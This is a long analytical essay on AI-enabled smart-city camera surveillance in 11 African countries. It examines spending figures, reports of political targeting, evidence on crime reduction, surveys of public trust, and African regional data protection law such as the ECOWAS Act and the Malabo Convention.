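Tony Roberts, a digital rights researcher, and Wairagala Wakabi, who directs the internet policy group CIPESA in Uganda, edited the study. The Open Society Foundation funded it, according to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*. The authors belong to the African Digital Rights Network, which IDS convenes and Inter Press Service describes as 50 activists, analysts and academics from 20 countries. They can reach people the police have watched, but some also campaign against the systems they assessed.

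The researchers studied systems that monitor public space by recognising faces or number plates. They took spending figures from public accounts and searched court records for prosecutions that used camera footage. All 11 countries had already bought such systems, so the study does not compare them with countries that had bought none.

*Nigeria leads Africa's $2.1 billion AI surveillance spending with $470 million investment* (Ozibo, 2026) lists the figures for each country. The last column below shows spending per camera.

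| Country | Known spending (US$ million) | Smart cameras, 2025 | US$ per camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 470 | 10,000 | 47,000 |
| Mauritius | 456 | 4,143 | 110,000 |
| Kenya | 219 | 2,000 | 110,000 |
| Zambia | 210 | 1,600 | 131,000 |
| Uganda | 189 | 5,000 | 38,000 |
| Senegal | 167 | 500 | 334,000 |
| Mozambique | 147 | 450 | 327,000 |
| Egypt | 58 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Zimbabwe | 10 | Unknown | – |
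| Algeria | Unknown | 5,000 | – |
| Rwanda | Unknown | 849 | – |

The ten known camera counts add up to 35,542. The nine sums of money add up to US$1.93 billion, slightly less than the "at least US$2 billion" in the IDS press release and the US$2.1 billion that Ozibo quotes. The difference hardly matters, because the true total is probably higher. Surveillance spending is often secret, and the accounts of all nine countries were incomplete.

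Senegal appears to have paid about 35 times as much per camera as Egypt, a gap that differences in equipment are unlikely to explain. Some totals must include control rooms and telephone networks, while others leave out part of what the government paid. Ranking the countries by spending is therefore a poor guide to how closely each one watches its residents.

Nigeria, at the top of the ranking, illustrates this. In August 2010 its government signed a US$470 million contract with the Chinese company ZTE for a national police communications system, according to *China Eximbank provides $399.5 preferential buyer’s credit*, an entry in AidData's database of Chinese lending. The contract covered a telephone network for up to 1.5 million lines, video conferencing, police databases, an emergency number and about 2,000 solar-powered cameras in Abuja and Lagos. The network then lay idle for years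 because it cost too much to run, while vandals and motorists destroyed much of the equipment. Ejike reports in *Federal Govt Inaugurates Team On $470m Security Camera Project* that the government later set up a team to oversee the network's repair.

The matching sum suggests that the study's figure for Nigeria is mainly this contract. If so, much of the money that the study describes as spending on "AI-enabled facial recognition" went on telephones, and Nigeria may not be Africa's largest buyer of that technology. Most of Nigeria's 10,000 cameras must come from other projects, whose cost may be missing from the total.

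Figures for other countries also vary between sources. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI use in Zambia's criminal justice system* (2026) puts the cost of Zambia's system at about US$250 million. The Observer, a Ugandan newspaper, gives figures of US$126 million and 1,800 cameras for Uganda's Huawei project, but these cover only Kampala.

The researchers concluded that none of the 11 countries has a legal framework that balances security with human rights. Almost all lack a dedicated statute on public cameras, facial recognition or AI. None of the governments assessed the risks to human rights before installing its system, according to *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS. The remedies the researchers propose, such as court warrants and independent oversight, largely match the principles in the 2021 review of six African countries'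 surveillance laws.

### Reports of political targeting

The two editors' public statements on Zimbabwe differ in strength. The March press release says that government critics "fear" the authorities use facial recognition to target them. Three weeks later, Wakabi told CIVICUS that Uganda and Zimbabwe use such systems to identify and monitor activists, opposition leaders and protesters, even after protests have ended. He gave no dates, names or documents in the interview, so the claim about Zimbabwe is best treated as a well-founded fear until someone documents a case.

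The fear that city cameras will be used against government critics is well founded in Zimbabwe because of how the state has treated its critics. Bulawayo24 describes a report by the monitoring group Intelwatch in which survivors of state spying and later brutality told of trauma and lasting mistrust. These accounts are first-hand, but they concern state surveillance in general, not city cameras in particular. According to the Zimbabwean news outlet CITE, cameras are in street lights and parking zones in Harare, Bulawayo and other cities, and the government presents them as a way to catch traffic offenders. But a Zimbabwean quoted by BusinessLIVE (2023) said the police can use footage to find protest leaders as well as robbers.

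Uganda's opposition voiced the same fear before the cameras were in place. Biometric Update's *Uganda invests $126M in CCTV with facial biometrics from Huawei* reported that when the government agreed to buy the Huawei system in 2019, a member of the Forum for Democratic Change called it "a tool to track us, hunt us and persecute us". The Observer later described a human rights report that named the Kampala project as a prime example of smart city systems used to spy on particular people. The most specific Ugandan allegation in CMS's summary is that a company's technicians helped security agencies intercept opposition communications. That would be a grave abuse, but it involves phones or computers, not street cameras.

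Wakabi says the Mozambican government has reportedly installed cameras in areas of strong political opposition, which suggests that it chose the sites for political reasons. But opposition voters may live mainly in crowded districts where any police force would put cameras. A researcher could separate the two explanations by comparing districts with similar crime, traffic and population but different voting records. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Mozambique* (2026) reports that unidentified gunmen, some in security force uniforms, shot dead at least ten opposition party officials between October 2024 and March 2025. Nothing links those killings to the cameras, but they show how dangerous it could be for the state to single out opponents there.

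The most alarming allegation comes from Kenya. According to CMS, the authorities used surveillance to monitor activists during the protests of 2024 and 2025, and unnamed people later abducted several of them. CMS does not specify the kind of surveillance. The abductions do not show that cameras were used to find the activists, because police can also find people through their phones, informers or social media posts. A court could learn more by ordering the police to hand over the control room's search records for the days before an abduction.

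ADF Magazine, published by the US military's Africa Command, also cites the Republic of Congo, where police arrested opposition figures, journalists and activists while cameras were spreading through the two largest cities. The timing alone doesn't show that the cameras led to the arrests. Yosr Jouini, who wrote the study's chapter on Algeria, is more careful and accepts that it may be impossible to confirm that a camera led to a particular arrest.

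None of these accounts rests on a court's finding or an official's admission, partly because the agencies involved keep their work secret. The weak evidence therefore does not mean that misuse is rare, but it also does not support ADF Magazine's summary that governments use the systems "primarily" against activists and the opposition. Supporting that claim would require a count of how many searches concerned critics rather than ordinary crimes such as car theft.

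### Leaks and mistakes by insiders

The evidence on leaks is firmer, and most of it comes from South Asia. Four people lost their jobs over the 2016 leak in Islamabad, car owners identified the pictures leaked in 2019 as being from Lahore, and Bangladesh's Election Commission named organisations that had leaked identity data.

Leaks are easier to prove than political targeting because the data ends up in public, where victims recognise themselves. A government also has less to lose by admitting that a clerk sold records than that it followed an opposition leader. The stronger evidence for leaks therefore probably reflects how easily they are exposed more than how common they are.

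Mistakes are even harder to detect, because people stopped by police after a false match may never learn that software flagged them. ADF Magazine reports that all 11 African countries fail to offer adequate redress for "smart surveillance errors or abuse", so researchers cannot rely on complaint records either.

A police force could easily reveal its mistakes by publishing how many alerts its software raised, how many people officers stopped because of them, and how many of those people were misidentified. It could also count the times it failed to supply footage to a defendant, as happened in the Ashfaq case in Lahore.

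### Whether the systems reduce crime

The researchers found "no compelling evidence" that smart surveillance had reduced terrorism or serious crime in any of the 11 countries, where the systems have been in place for five to ten years. Roberts told the magazine Jeune Afrique that "in no country have we observed any effort to measure their effectiveness", according to ADF Magazine. Without such measurement, the lack of evidence does not show that the systems had no effect.

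The court records showed few prosecutions that relied on surveillance footage, which is disappointing for systems that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The records suggest that the cameras did little to help fight crime, but the evidence is limited. Cameras could deter a robbery, leaving nothing to prosecute, or lead police to a suspect who then confesses. Courts may also not record where evidence came from.

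ITWeb Africa's *Nigeria leads Africa in $470m AI surveillance spend* sets the country's continuing kidnappings beside its spending on cameras. The kidnappings are weaker evidence that cameras don't work than they seem, because the technical obstacles the article describes, such as criminals who route calls through several towers, concern phone tracking. Vandals have also wrecked the camera network, so we can't tell from it what a working one would do. Any estimate of the benefits of cameras should therefore account for maintenance.

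Officials in Algiers, where the government is expanding the surveillance network to about 7,400 cameras, report smoother traffic and faster responses to incidents, according to AlgeriaTech. Both benefits are plausible and useful, but ordinary cameras might achieve them without facial recognition.

A sound test has to compare places with and without new cameras, both before and after installation:

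effect = (change in crime with cameras) − (change in crime without cameras)

Suppose robberies fall from 1,000 to 850 in districts that get cameras, and from 1,000 to 900 in similar districts that do not. The police could truthfully announce a 15% fall in the districts with cameras. But robberies also fell by 100 in the districts without them, so the police can attribute only 50 of the 150 fewer robberies to the cameras.

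Even the apparent effect of 50 robberies could be due to chance. If robberies happen independently of one another, the standard deviation of the estimate is the square root of the sum of the four counts, √3,750, or about 61, so an effect of 50 is less than one standard deviation. With ten times as many robberies in each group, the same percentages would give an effect of 500 and a standard deviation of about 194, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. A trial in a handful of streets will almost always record too few robberies to distinguish an effect like this from chance.

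The test also needs a good measure of crime. Cameras can raise the number of crimes police record because officers see more of them, so researchers should also ask residents whether they have been victims. They should check neighbouring streets, since robbers may move there, and log how many cameras work. They also need a third group of districts with ordinary cameras, because the case for facial recognition depends on what it adds to video alone.

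The official figures from Islamabad and Lahore fall far short of this standard. The 11-country study does not meet it either, because it looked for evidence produced by governments and did not run a trial.

In April 2026, President Bola Tinubu announced more than 5,000 AI-equipped cameras for Plateau State, Nigeria, starting in the city of Jos (Kassouwi, 2026, *Nigeria Targets Insecurity With 5,000 AI Surveillance Cameras in Plateau*). Installing that many cameras takes time, so some districts must wait. If officials drew lots to decide the order, they could fairly compare districts that have cameras with those still waiting, at almost no extra cost.

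Governments have reason to run such a test before they buy. A lack of evidence that the cameras work weakens any claim that they are necessary under human rights law, though it does not prove that they fail. The press release overstates the case by describing Zambia and Senegal as having no terrorist threat or serious crime challenges, since every country has murders and robberies. Wakabi's later wording, that both face "relatively low terrorism threats", is easier to defend and still puts pressure on their governments to explain the expense. Governments are still buying, and Guinea signed a US$56 million agreement the day after the study came out.

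### Whether legal gaps cause misuse

Only Mozambique among the 11 countries lacks a general data protection law, so the lack of one cannot explain most of the reported misuse. The researchers blame weak law for much of the danger. The table compares six of the countries, and its last column draws on Inter Press Service, Wakabi's interview with CIVICUS, and CMS.

| Country | Data protection law | How it applies to police | Reported political targeting |
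|---|---|---|---|
| Mozambique | None | No general duties | Cameras reportedly stand in opposition areas |
| Uganda | 2019 | Police need no consent but must keep data accurate and secure | Wakabi's claim that the system identifies protesters |
| Zimbabwe | 2021 | Critics say it leaves too much room for mass surveillance | Critics' fears, and the same claim by Wakabi |
| Kenya | 2019 | Regulations may exempt most police work | Monitoring of activists by unspecified means |
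| Egypt | 2020 | Excludes police data | No specific case |
| Zambia | 2021 | Covers law enforcement | No specific case |

Kenya's data protection law was almost five years old when the 2024 protests began, so having a law was not enough to prevent the alleged monitoring. We can't tell from this group whether things would have been worse without one, because there is only one country to compare with the other ten. The lack of a statute on public cameras or facial recognition, which the researchers stress, also can't explain why some countries are accused of more than others, because almost every country has this gap.

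Broader state exemptions do not correspond to more detailed reports of misuse either. Egypt's law has the broadest exemption in the table and Uganda's has one of the narrower ones, yet the detailed allegations concern Uganda. This may only be because activists find it too dangerous to collect evidence in Egypt, but it may also mean that other statutes matter more than the exemption in a data protection law. The human rights report described in The Observer blames Uganda's vague national security and terrorism laws, which officials cite to justify watching journalists and opponents.

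Weak regulators explain why misuse continues better than why it starts. Understaffing at a data protection authority doesn't give an official a reason to track an opposition leader, but he may stop if he expects an inspector to read his search history. Kenya's authority is active, but it deals mostly with companies. In Zambia, a minister conceded in 2019 that the country had too little legislation to regulate surveillance technology, according to the campaign network APC. The Data Protection Act followed in 2021 and covers the police, but the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice found that the AI in the Safe City system still has no specialised independent oversight. Police, prison, drug enforcement, immigration and anti-terrorism officers all have access to that system.

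The political system is the explanation that best fits the reported misuse. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that corruption and impunity in Africa are much older than AI. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Uganda* (2026) reports that the Ugandan authorities violently suppressed the opposition in 2025 and brought back military trials for civilians. A government that does this is unlikely to obey a rule on deleting footage. Mauritius, a richer country and a long-standing democracy, has about three smart cameras per thousand people, far more than Uganda, but neither Inter Press Service nor Wakabi describes a case of political targeting there.

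Kenya fits this explanation less well. It has competitive elections and judges who have twice halted a national identity scheme, but protesters still disappeared. Politics and law are also not entirely separate causes. A government that wants to watch its opponents can write itself a broad exemption and underfund the regulator, so the legal gap may result from the same intention. With so few countries, and so little direct evidence about what their police do with the cameras, nobody can work out how much each cause contributes. Most likely, political leaders supply the motive for targeting critics, while gaps in the law make it easier to carry out and hide.

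Insider leaks usually serve a clerk's interests rather than the government's, so ministers have little reason to oppose basic security rules. These rules could do more to prevent leaks than to prevent misuse by the government itself. Governments can introduce them before passing a data protection law, as with the user logs in Islamabad's control room.

New legislation may soon allow a better test of whether laws reduce misuse. Zambia's cabinet approved in principle a replacement for the Data Protection Act that would cover AI, but had not put a bill before parliament by July 2026. ITWeb Africa reports that a Nigerian bill would class surveillance as a high-risk use of AI and require yearly impact assessments from developers. If police in either country had to enter a case number for every face search, an auditor could count the searches without one before and after the new law took effect.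 That count would measure misuse directly, without depending on whether activists feel safe enough to report it.

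## What is known about public trust

Supporters of data protection laws often argue that such laws raise public trust, but people use the word "trust" for at least three things. A woman in Nairobi may doubt that the police will protect images of her and avoid a protest because of the cameras, yet still borrow money through a phone app. Researchers can measure her confidence in the police with opinion surveys and her willingness to use an app by observing which services she chooses. Her readiness to protest is harder to measure because nobody can count the protests she would otherwise have joined, so researchers often rely on interviews.

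### Trust in the institutions that hold the data

The survey network Afrobarometer has asked people across Africa about government monitoring of phones, but not of streets. *Are Africans' freedoms slipping away?* (Logan and Penar, 2019) reports on 45,823 face-to-face interviews in 34 countries between 2016 and 2018. Respondents chose between letting the government listen in on private communications to prevent violence and giving people a right to communicate in private. On average, 53% chose the right to privacy and 43% chose government monitoring, with each country counted equally regardless of population.

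Support for privacy ranged from 75% in São Tomé and Príncipe to 24% in Mali. Logan and Penar suggest that extremist violence may explain the low figures in Mali, Burkina Faso, Cameroon and Kenya. This can only be part of the explanation, because majorities in Nigeria (54%) and Mozambique (57%) chose privacy although both countries also face armed groups. In Zimbabwe, 69% chose privacy. A national breakdown by Afrobarometer (2022), apparently from the same survey round, shows that half of all Zimbabweans felt "very strongly" about privacy and that support was 76% in urban areas.

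These answers show what people think a government should be allowed to do, which is not quite the same as whether they trust it. Someone may trust the police and still object to phone tapping on principle, or distrust them and accept it because they fear bombs more. People may also judge a street camera less harshly than a tapped phone. In the same interviews, 62% were willing to accept curfews and roadblocks for security.

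*Africans are increasingly online* (Sunderland, Torsu and Asunka, 2026) reports a newer survey about worry over personal data in general. Interviewers spoke by telephone with 1,200 adult internet users in each of seven African countries in late 2024. On average, 52% worried "sometimes" or "always" that others might track or use their data, ranging from 18% in Tanzania to 65% in Nigeria. The question did not distinguish between the police, banks and thieves, so the answers do not show whom people distrust.

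Kenyans seem to doubt that they control their data once a company has it. In *A fair exchange*, a survey by the research organisation Cenfri, 72% of respondents believed they owned their data, but 48% said control passed to a financial provider once it held the data.

### Residents who welcome cameras

Many city residents want more surveillance. The best evidence comes from India, where *Status of Policing in India Report 2023* (Aasif, Beohar and colleagues, 2023) draws on 9,779 face-to-face interviews from August 2022. The interviews took place in three cities in each of 12 states, counting Delhi as a state, with equal numbers of poor, lower-income, middle-income and high-income neighbourhoods. Of those interviewed, 72% fully agreed that cameras help to monitor and reduce crime. Only 25% fully agreed that cameras in public places create a risk of illegal mass surveillance, though another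 27% agreed somewhat.

In a survey by the campaign group Common Cause and the research centre CSDS (2023), half of the respondents fully supported government and police use of facial recognition. But support depended heavily on whom the police wanted to identify.

| Facial recognition to identify | Support | Against |
|---|---|---|
| People in communal riots or disturbing law and order | 75% | 11% |
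| People protesting against the government or laws | 61% | 24% |
| Ordinary citizens, regardless of crime | 39% | 44% |

The last row is the most relevant to a system like Islamabad's, which can match faces against the national identity register. More people opposed this use than supported it.

In slums, 46% of residents thought the government was justified "to a great extent" in using cameras to curb protests, compared with 58% in high-income areas. The government was three times more likely to have installed the cameras in slums than those in wealthier areas, where residents more often had their own.

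Because the researchers sampled rich and poor neighbourhoods equally, the overall figure of 52% could overstate support in a mostly poor city. But if 40% of residents lived in slums, 30% in lower-income areas, 20% in middle-income areas and 10% in high-income areas, the figure would still be about 51%. Support varied much more between states, from 29% in West Bengal to 84% in Gujarat.

In the survey, people with a college education were the most likely to have heard of the Supreme Court's privacy ruling in the *Puttaswamy* case, but they were also the most likely to believe that cameras reduce crime and less likely to fear illegal mass surveillance. These results cast doubt on the view of experts the researchers consulted, who blamed public support for surveillance on ignorance of its dangers and of privacy rights. A better explanation may be that poor people have had worse experiences with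 the police.

Support for cameras came with reservations about the officers who use them. Only 16% of respondents believed the police had adequate training in surveillance technology, and four in five wanted investigators to get a warrant before checking somebody's phone or computer, at least in some cases. Many people apparently want the police to have powerful tools but to be supervised by somebody else.

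Their approval may also rest on a mistaken belief that the cameras reduce crime. Aasif and colleagues compared the number of cameras per police station with crime rates in each state from 2016 to 2020 and found no statistically significant relationship. This is a weak test because states with more crime may buy more cameras, but it does not support the majority's belief.

### Using and paying for a safer service

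Unlike surveys, experiments can show whether people would give anything up for privacy, because they make people choose. For example, a borrower might be offered the same loan for 100 shillings from a lender that shares her data or 110 shillings from one that does not. If she takes the more expensive loan, privacy is worth at least 10 shillings to her.

In 2019 research in Kenya and India, CGAP, a partnership based at the World Bank that works on financial services for poor people, asked low-income customers to choose between loans. *Data Privacy Concerns Influence Financial Behaviors in India, Kenya* reports that they generally chose loans with higher interest rates if these came with stronger privacy protection. The loans were hypothetical, so nobody had to pay the extra interest.

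CGAP then tested real borrowing decisions. Its *Study Shows Kenyan Borrowers Value Data Privacy, Even During Pandemic* describes the outcome as evidence against the "privacy paradox", a pattern found mostly in richer countries, where people say they care about privacy but give it up for very small rewards. Poor Kenyans' choices matched their stated concern, even when the pandemic had made money tight. From six experiments across the two countries, CGAP concluded that customers would choose and pay for products with better data protection.

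These results undermine the idea that privacy is a luxury for the rich. They are much weaker evidence about attitudes to street cameras, because pedestrians cannot choose who films them. Sign-ups to Punjab's voluntary schemes for sharing shop cameras and live phone video with the Safe Cities Authority could provide a comparable measure. If sign-ups fell after a leak and recovered after a credible reform, that would be better evidence of trust than a survey answer.

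People may keep using a service they do not trust. Nigerians were the most worried of the seven nationalities in the telephone survey, but also the most active online, with 92% using the internet at least a few times a week. Tanzanians worried least and had the lowest figure, 73%. The sample contained only internet users, so it missed anyone whom worry had kept offline. Many of those who are online may feel that they have no alternative, or may not know how to protect themselves. Sunderland and colleagues found that only 32% were at least somewhat familiar with tools for protecting their privacy, and 36% had reviewed their social media privacy settings in the past year.

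### Speaking and protesting while watched

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activity, such as protesting, because they fear being watched. The legal scholar Daniel Solove has explained that this is hard to prove because nobody can know for certain what people would have said without surveillance, and a court that took people at their word would have to accept every claim of feeling silenced.

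Some researchers have looked for changes in behaviour instead. *'I started seeing shadows everywhere'* (Stevens, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies that compared Google searches or visits to Wikipedia pages before and after the Snowden revelations of 2013. In other studies, researchers reminded some participants of government surveillance and found them less willing to share unpopular opinions or take part in politics online. Such studies can detect whether people search or write less, but not whether an opposition group has stopped recruiting.

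The most detailed African evidence comes from *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2023), which draws on 32 interviews in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe with opposition members, journalists, human rights defenders and civil society leaders. The researchers chose people who had experienced government surveillance or strongly suspected it.

Nearly all participants described similar changes. They censored themselves, people avoided anyone who seemed to be under surveillance, and members of political groups stopped trusting one another. One Ugandan had to "talk in parables" on air because of pressure from the owners of television stations. A Zimbabwean artist had turned down paying clients for fear of a clash with the authorities. Another Zimbabwean said that activists now held small demonstrations with trusted friends instead of organising large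 ones. Relying only on trusted friends stops a movement from growing, which matters more than the silencing of any single opinion.

The article by Stevens and colleagues covers Zimbabwe in more depth, drawing on 11 people who had been targets and one state security agent. Some quotations appear in both articles, so neither independently confirms the other. Wairagala Wakabi co-wrote the article on Uganda and Zimbabwe and also co-edited the study of smart cameras in 11 African countries. Unwanted Witness, a Ugandan campaign group, reports similar self-censorship from case studies in seven countries.

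Cameras play a small part in these accounts. The Zimbabweans mostly feared informers, whom the state can hire cheaply because wages are low. Informers passed on messages from private WhatsApp groups, and one activist discovered that her boyfriend was an agent. Officials also let people know they were being watched. When one woman went to notify the police of a meeting, they questioned her about her social media posts instead. A government can therefore frighten people without advanced technology, as long as people believe they are being watched.

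Murray and colleagues argue that the effect of one surveillance technique can't be isolated, since agencies combine several. This fairly describes how activists experience surveillance, but a city council deciding whether to buy facial recognition needs to know how much the cameras would add to existing fear.

The interviews also cannot show how common self-censorship is. Activists the state has watched are probably more affected than the average resident. However, the most frightened people may not have been interviewed, because several people the researchers approached in Zimbabwe declined or did not reply.

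Population surveys measure how free ordinary people feel to speak, but they do not show whether surveillance is the cause. In the 34 countries Logan and Penar studied, 68% said that people must "often" or "always" be careful about what they say about politics. Across the 20 countries with older data, the figure had risen by nine percentage points in a decade. More recently, Okello, Appiah and Asunka, in *Demand for civic space holds strong across Africa*, found that a majority felt "completely" free to say what they think in only 13 of 38 countries. In the Indian survey, 65% were very or somewhat scared of legal action if they posted a political or social opinion that hurt some group's feelings. People may give such answers because of arrests, strict speech laws or hostile neighbours rather than surveillance.

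A survey experiment could isolate the effect of cameras on people's willingness to attend a march. Interviewers would describe a peaceful march to 1,200 people and tell a randomly chosen half that the police would use facial recognition there. If 40% of one group and 34% of the other said they would attend, the six-point difference, with a standard error of about 2.8 points, would be just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. The answers would show only what people intended to do, but the random assignment would rule out differences in politics or income as the cause.

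### Who has heard of the law

Only 16% of the Indian respondents to the 2022 survey had heard of *Puttaswamy*, the landmark privacy judgment issued five years earlier. The sample was entirely urban, so the share in the whole country was probably lower.

Evidence on awareness in Africa is thinner. Okoro and colleagues questioned a small group of Nigerian lawyers in 2024. The lawyers thought that ordinary Nigerians knew little about data protection, and suspected that some regulators and other lawyers were not fully aware of the Data Protection Act either. They are well placed to judge their own profession, but the opinions of so few lawyers cannot establish what the public knows.

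In *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa*, Aryee, Davies and colleagues (2025) asked about AI policy rather than public trust. They received 156 responses through university networks in five countries. Of the respondents, 49% were unfamiliar with AI policies and regulations, and 69% did not know whether their country had a national AI policy or strategy. Nearly 58% of the responses came from Ghana and only about eight came from Kenya, so the results cannot be used to compare countries. The general public is unlikely to know more about AI policy than these respondents, who were connected to universities.

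### Does passing a law raise trust?

Several of the Nigerian lawyers argued that people will not trust AI without strong, enforceable laws. For a new data protection law to work this way, people have to know about it, believe that somebody enforces it, and act differently as a result. Researchers have measured something close to each step, but not in the same people or countries.

| Step | Closest evidence | Why it falls short |
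|---|---|---|
| People know about the law | 16% of urban Indians surveyed knew of the privacy ruling | Concerns a court ruling, not a data protection law |
| They believe that somebody enforces it | Nigerian lawyers had limited confidence in institutions | Shows the opinion of a few lawyers, not the public |
| They change what they do | Borrowers in Kenya and India chose loans with better privacy | Tests a lender's offer, not a law |

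Low awareness alone could make a law's effect small. Suppose 16% of people know about a law, and assume that half of them believe the authority enforces it and that half of those change their behaviour. The law then directly affects only 4% of the population. Passing a law may therefore achieve little without publicity and visible enforcement. A law can still help people who have never heard of it, for instance by preventing leaks that would have made them distrust a service.

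India had no general data protection law when the Indian survey's interviews took place, but half of the respondents fully supported facial recognition by the state. This is evidence against the stronger claim that people will not accept surveillance without a law.

A data protection law also does not guarantee that people stop worrying. All seven countries in the 2024 telephone survey had such laws, but the share of worried internet users ranged from 18% to 65%. In Kenya, where the data protection authority is active, it was 57%. This does not prove that Kenya's law failed, because Kenyans might have worried even more without it. Enforcement can also increase worry for good reasons. A customer who receives a breach notice learns that her data is at risk, which makes her safer but may reduce her trust in the company.

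Researchers will soon be able to study the question more directly in India, where most duties under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act start in May 2027. They could repeat the 2022 questions before and after that date, and ask whether people have heard of the Act and expect anyone to enforce it. Because the Act starts everywhere at once, they could not compare states with and without it. But they could explain the Act to a randomly chosen half of the respondents and see whether this changes their answers about the police. The explanation might well lower trust, because to be accurate it would have to mention that the Act exempts most police work on crime.

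## What African regional frameworks provide

Where national law is missing or exempts the police, residents might look to agreements between African governments for protection. Two of these agreements, a West African act of 2010 and the African Union's Malabo Convention of 2014, impose binding data protection duties today. A newer trade protocol will bind states that ratify (formally accept) it. The remaining texts are models and policies that governments don't have to follow.

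| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOWAS Supplementary Act, 2010 | All 12 members of the West African bloc | A national data protection framework and authority | Binding; revised version adopted in July 2026 |
| Malabo Convention, 2014 | States that ratify it, at least 16 | The same, plus rules on cybercrime and electronic commerce | In force since 8 June 2023 |
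| Digital trade protocol, 2024, with data transfer annex, 2025 | States that ratify it, once 22 have done so | Free movement of data for trade, with exceptions | Not in force when the annex was adopted |
| SADC Model Law, 2013 | Nobody | A sample statute for southern African parliaments | Available to copy |
| AU Data Policy Framework, 2022 | Nobody | Compatible national rules on data | Endorsed |
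| AU AI strategy, 2024 | Nobody | National AI strategies and safeguards | Endorsed |

### West Africa's Supplementary Act

The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) has the rules that are hardest for a government to avoid. Its Supplementary Act on Personal Data Protection (ECOWAS, 2010) is part of the bloc's treaty, so it needs no separate ratification. The Act takes effect through publication in the ECOWAS journal and each member's official gazette.

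Each member must create a legal framework for personal data. When the state processes data for policing or security, a law or regulation must authorise this, and the data protection authority must give a reasoned opinion beforehand. The authority's permission is also needed to use biometric data or national identity numbers, or to link separate databases. If police in Accra wanted to match faces from street cameras against an identity register, they would need a published rule under the Act, and the regulator would see the plan before it took effect. They could keep the footage only for a period set by regulation, which is a firmer limit than Kenya's "reasonably necessary".

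However, other laws can exempt policing and state security from the Act. The article on regulators is also oddly weak, because it directs each member to establish a data protection authority but then provides that states without one "shall be encouraged" to do so. In early 2026, sixteen years after the signing, Paradigm Initiative still listed Guinea-Bissau, Liberia and Sierra Leone as countries without a strong data protection law.

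The Act also covers fewer people than it used to. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left ECOWAS in January 2025 (Sow and Li, 2025, *Réformer la CEDEAO pour une ère en mutation*). Their residents still have national data protection laws, but presumably can no longer bring new complaints to the regional court.

ECOWAS has since updated the Act. In November 2024, experts from ministries and data protection authorities met in Accra to approve a draft, as ECOWAS's *Member States Experts Validate the Revised Supplementary Act A/SA.1/01/10* (2024) reports. The bloc's parliament gave a favourable opinion on 15 May 2026, according to allAfrica's *West Africa* (2026). ECOWAS's *Final Communique* (2026) records that heads of state adopted the revised version in Lungi, Sierra Leone, on 19 July.

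Lukanda (2026), in *ECOWAS Strengthens Its Data Protection Framework*, explains that the 2010 text followed a now-obsolete 1995 European directive. The revision adds duties to report data breaches and keep records of processing, gives regulators more independence, and sets stricter conditions for sending data outside Africa. Lukanda writes for businesses and does not discuss the police, so it is unclear whether the revision narrows the exemption for security agencies.

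Under the 2010 text, revisions take effect through publication, as the original did. The ECOWAS Commission must publish a revision within thirty days of signature, and each member state must publish it within thirty days of the Commission's notice. If the new text kept this procedure and officials met the deadlines, the revision took effect in the autumn of 2026. National parliaments will still have to adapt their laws.

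### What the Malabo Convention requires

The African Union adopted the Malabo Convention in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, on 27 June 2014. Articles 8 to 23 deal with personal data (African Union, 2014). Much of the wording closely follows the ECOWAS Act.

Article 13 of the Malabo Convention sets out six principles: a lawful basis such as consent or a public task, fairness, a limited purpose and storage period, accuracy, transparency, and security. Kenya's Data Protection Act requires almost everything in these principles and in the convention's later articles on access, objection and correction.

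The rules on regulators are more demanding. Every party must set up an independent data protection authority and give it enough staff, money and equipment. Its members may not serve in the government, run a business or own shares in technology companies, and nobody may give them instructions. Bangladesh's regulator, which works under the Prime Minister's Office, would not meet these independence requirements. The authority must be able to audit any processing, handle complaints, impose fines and, in an emergency, stop a system after hearing both sides. It must also keep a public directory of data processing, where residents could look for the cameras on their street.

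Article 14 prohibits processing that reveals sensitive matters such as ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or health. Biometric data is not on the list, but a camera that identifies people entering a mosque or an opposition party's office could still fall under the prohibition because it reveals their religion or politics. However, the article has ten exceptions, including one for criminal investigations that have begun and one for any task in the public interest, which police lawyers could argue covers almost any camera system.

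Article 10 requires the authority's permission before biometric data is processed. It also has a separate procedure for government processing related to security and crime, which must be authorised by a law or regulation after the authority has given "informed advice". The text does not make clear which procedure applies to police facial recognition. If both apply, the authority can block the system, but if only the second applies, the government must ask for the authority's opinion and may ignore it. Governments will prefer the second reading, but even that would require a published rule for face-matching.

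The convention says that nobody should be subject to a decision with legal or similarly serious effects if it rests solely on automated processing "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects". This clearly covers a computer-generated score of how likely someone is to commit a crime. It less clearly covers face-matching, which identifies people rather than evaluating them. Like Kenya's rule, this rule does not apply when an officer makes the decision, but unlike Kenya's, it has no exceptions for contracts, consent or authorising laws.

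The convention's widest gap is in Article 9, which covers data processing for public security, defence and prosecution "subject to the exceptions defined by specific provisions of other extant laws", but does not require those exceptions to be necessary or proportionate. Egypt could therefore probably ratify the convention and keep its exclusion of police data. Another article requires parties to make companies criminally liable for offences under the convention but leaves out the state and public institutions, although individual officers can still be prosecuted.

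Under the convention, a controller may send data outside the African Union only if the destination protects it adequately or the authority gives permission. A police force would have to meet this condition to let an engineer in China log in to its cameras, but not to let in an engineer in South Sudan, which belongs to the union but has no data protection law.

The convention does not require impact assessments or breach notification, both of which matter for city cameras. Its cybersecurity chapter partly compensates by obliging parties to require technology vendors to have independent experts test their products for vulnerabilities, and to tell customers about the flaws and how to fix them. A city buying cameras could use that information before signing a contract. Few national laws seem to contain such a rule.

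### Nine years to enter into force

Work on the convention began with a declaration by African ministers in Johannesburg in 2009. The title of the first draft, from 2011, mentioned only confidence and security in cyberspace. Consultations followed, and an online petition opposed the text in 2013, according to a timeline in Diplo's *The Malabo Convention* (2024).

The convention needed fifteen ratifications, and it took effect thirty days after the African Union received the last of them. Mauritania supplied the fifteenth on 9 May 2023, as Power Law Africa's *African Union* (2023) reports, so the convention entered into force on 8 June. (Diplo's timeline gives 2024, which is wrong.)

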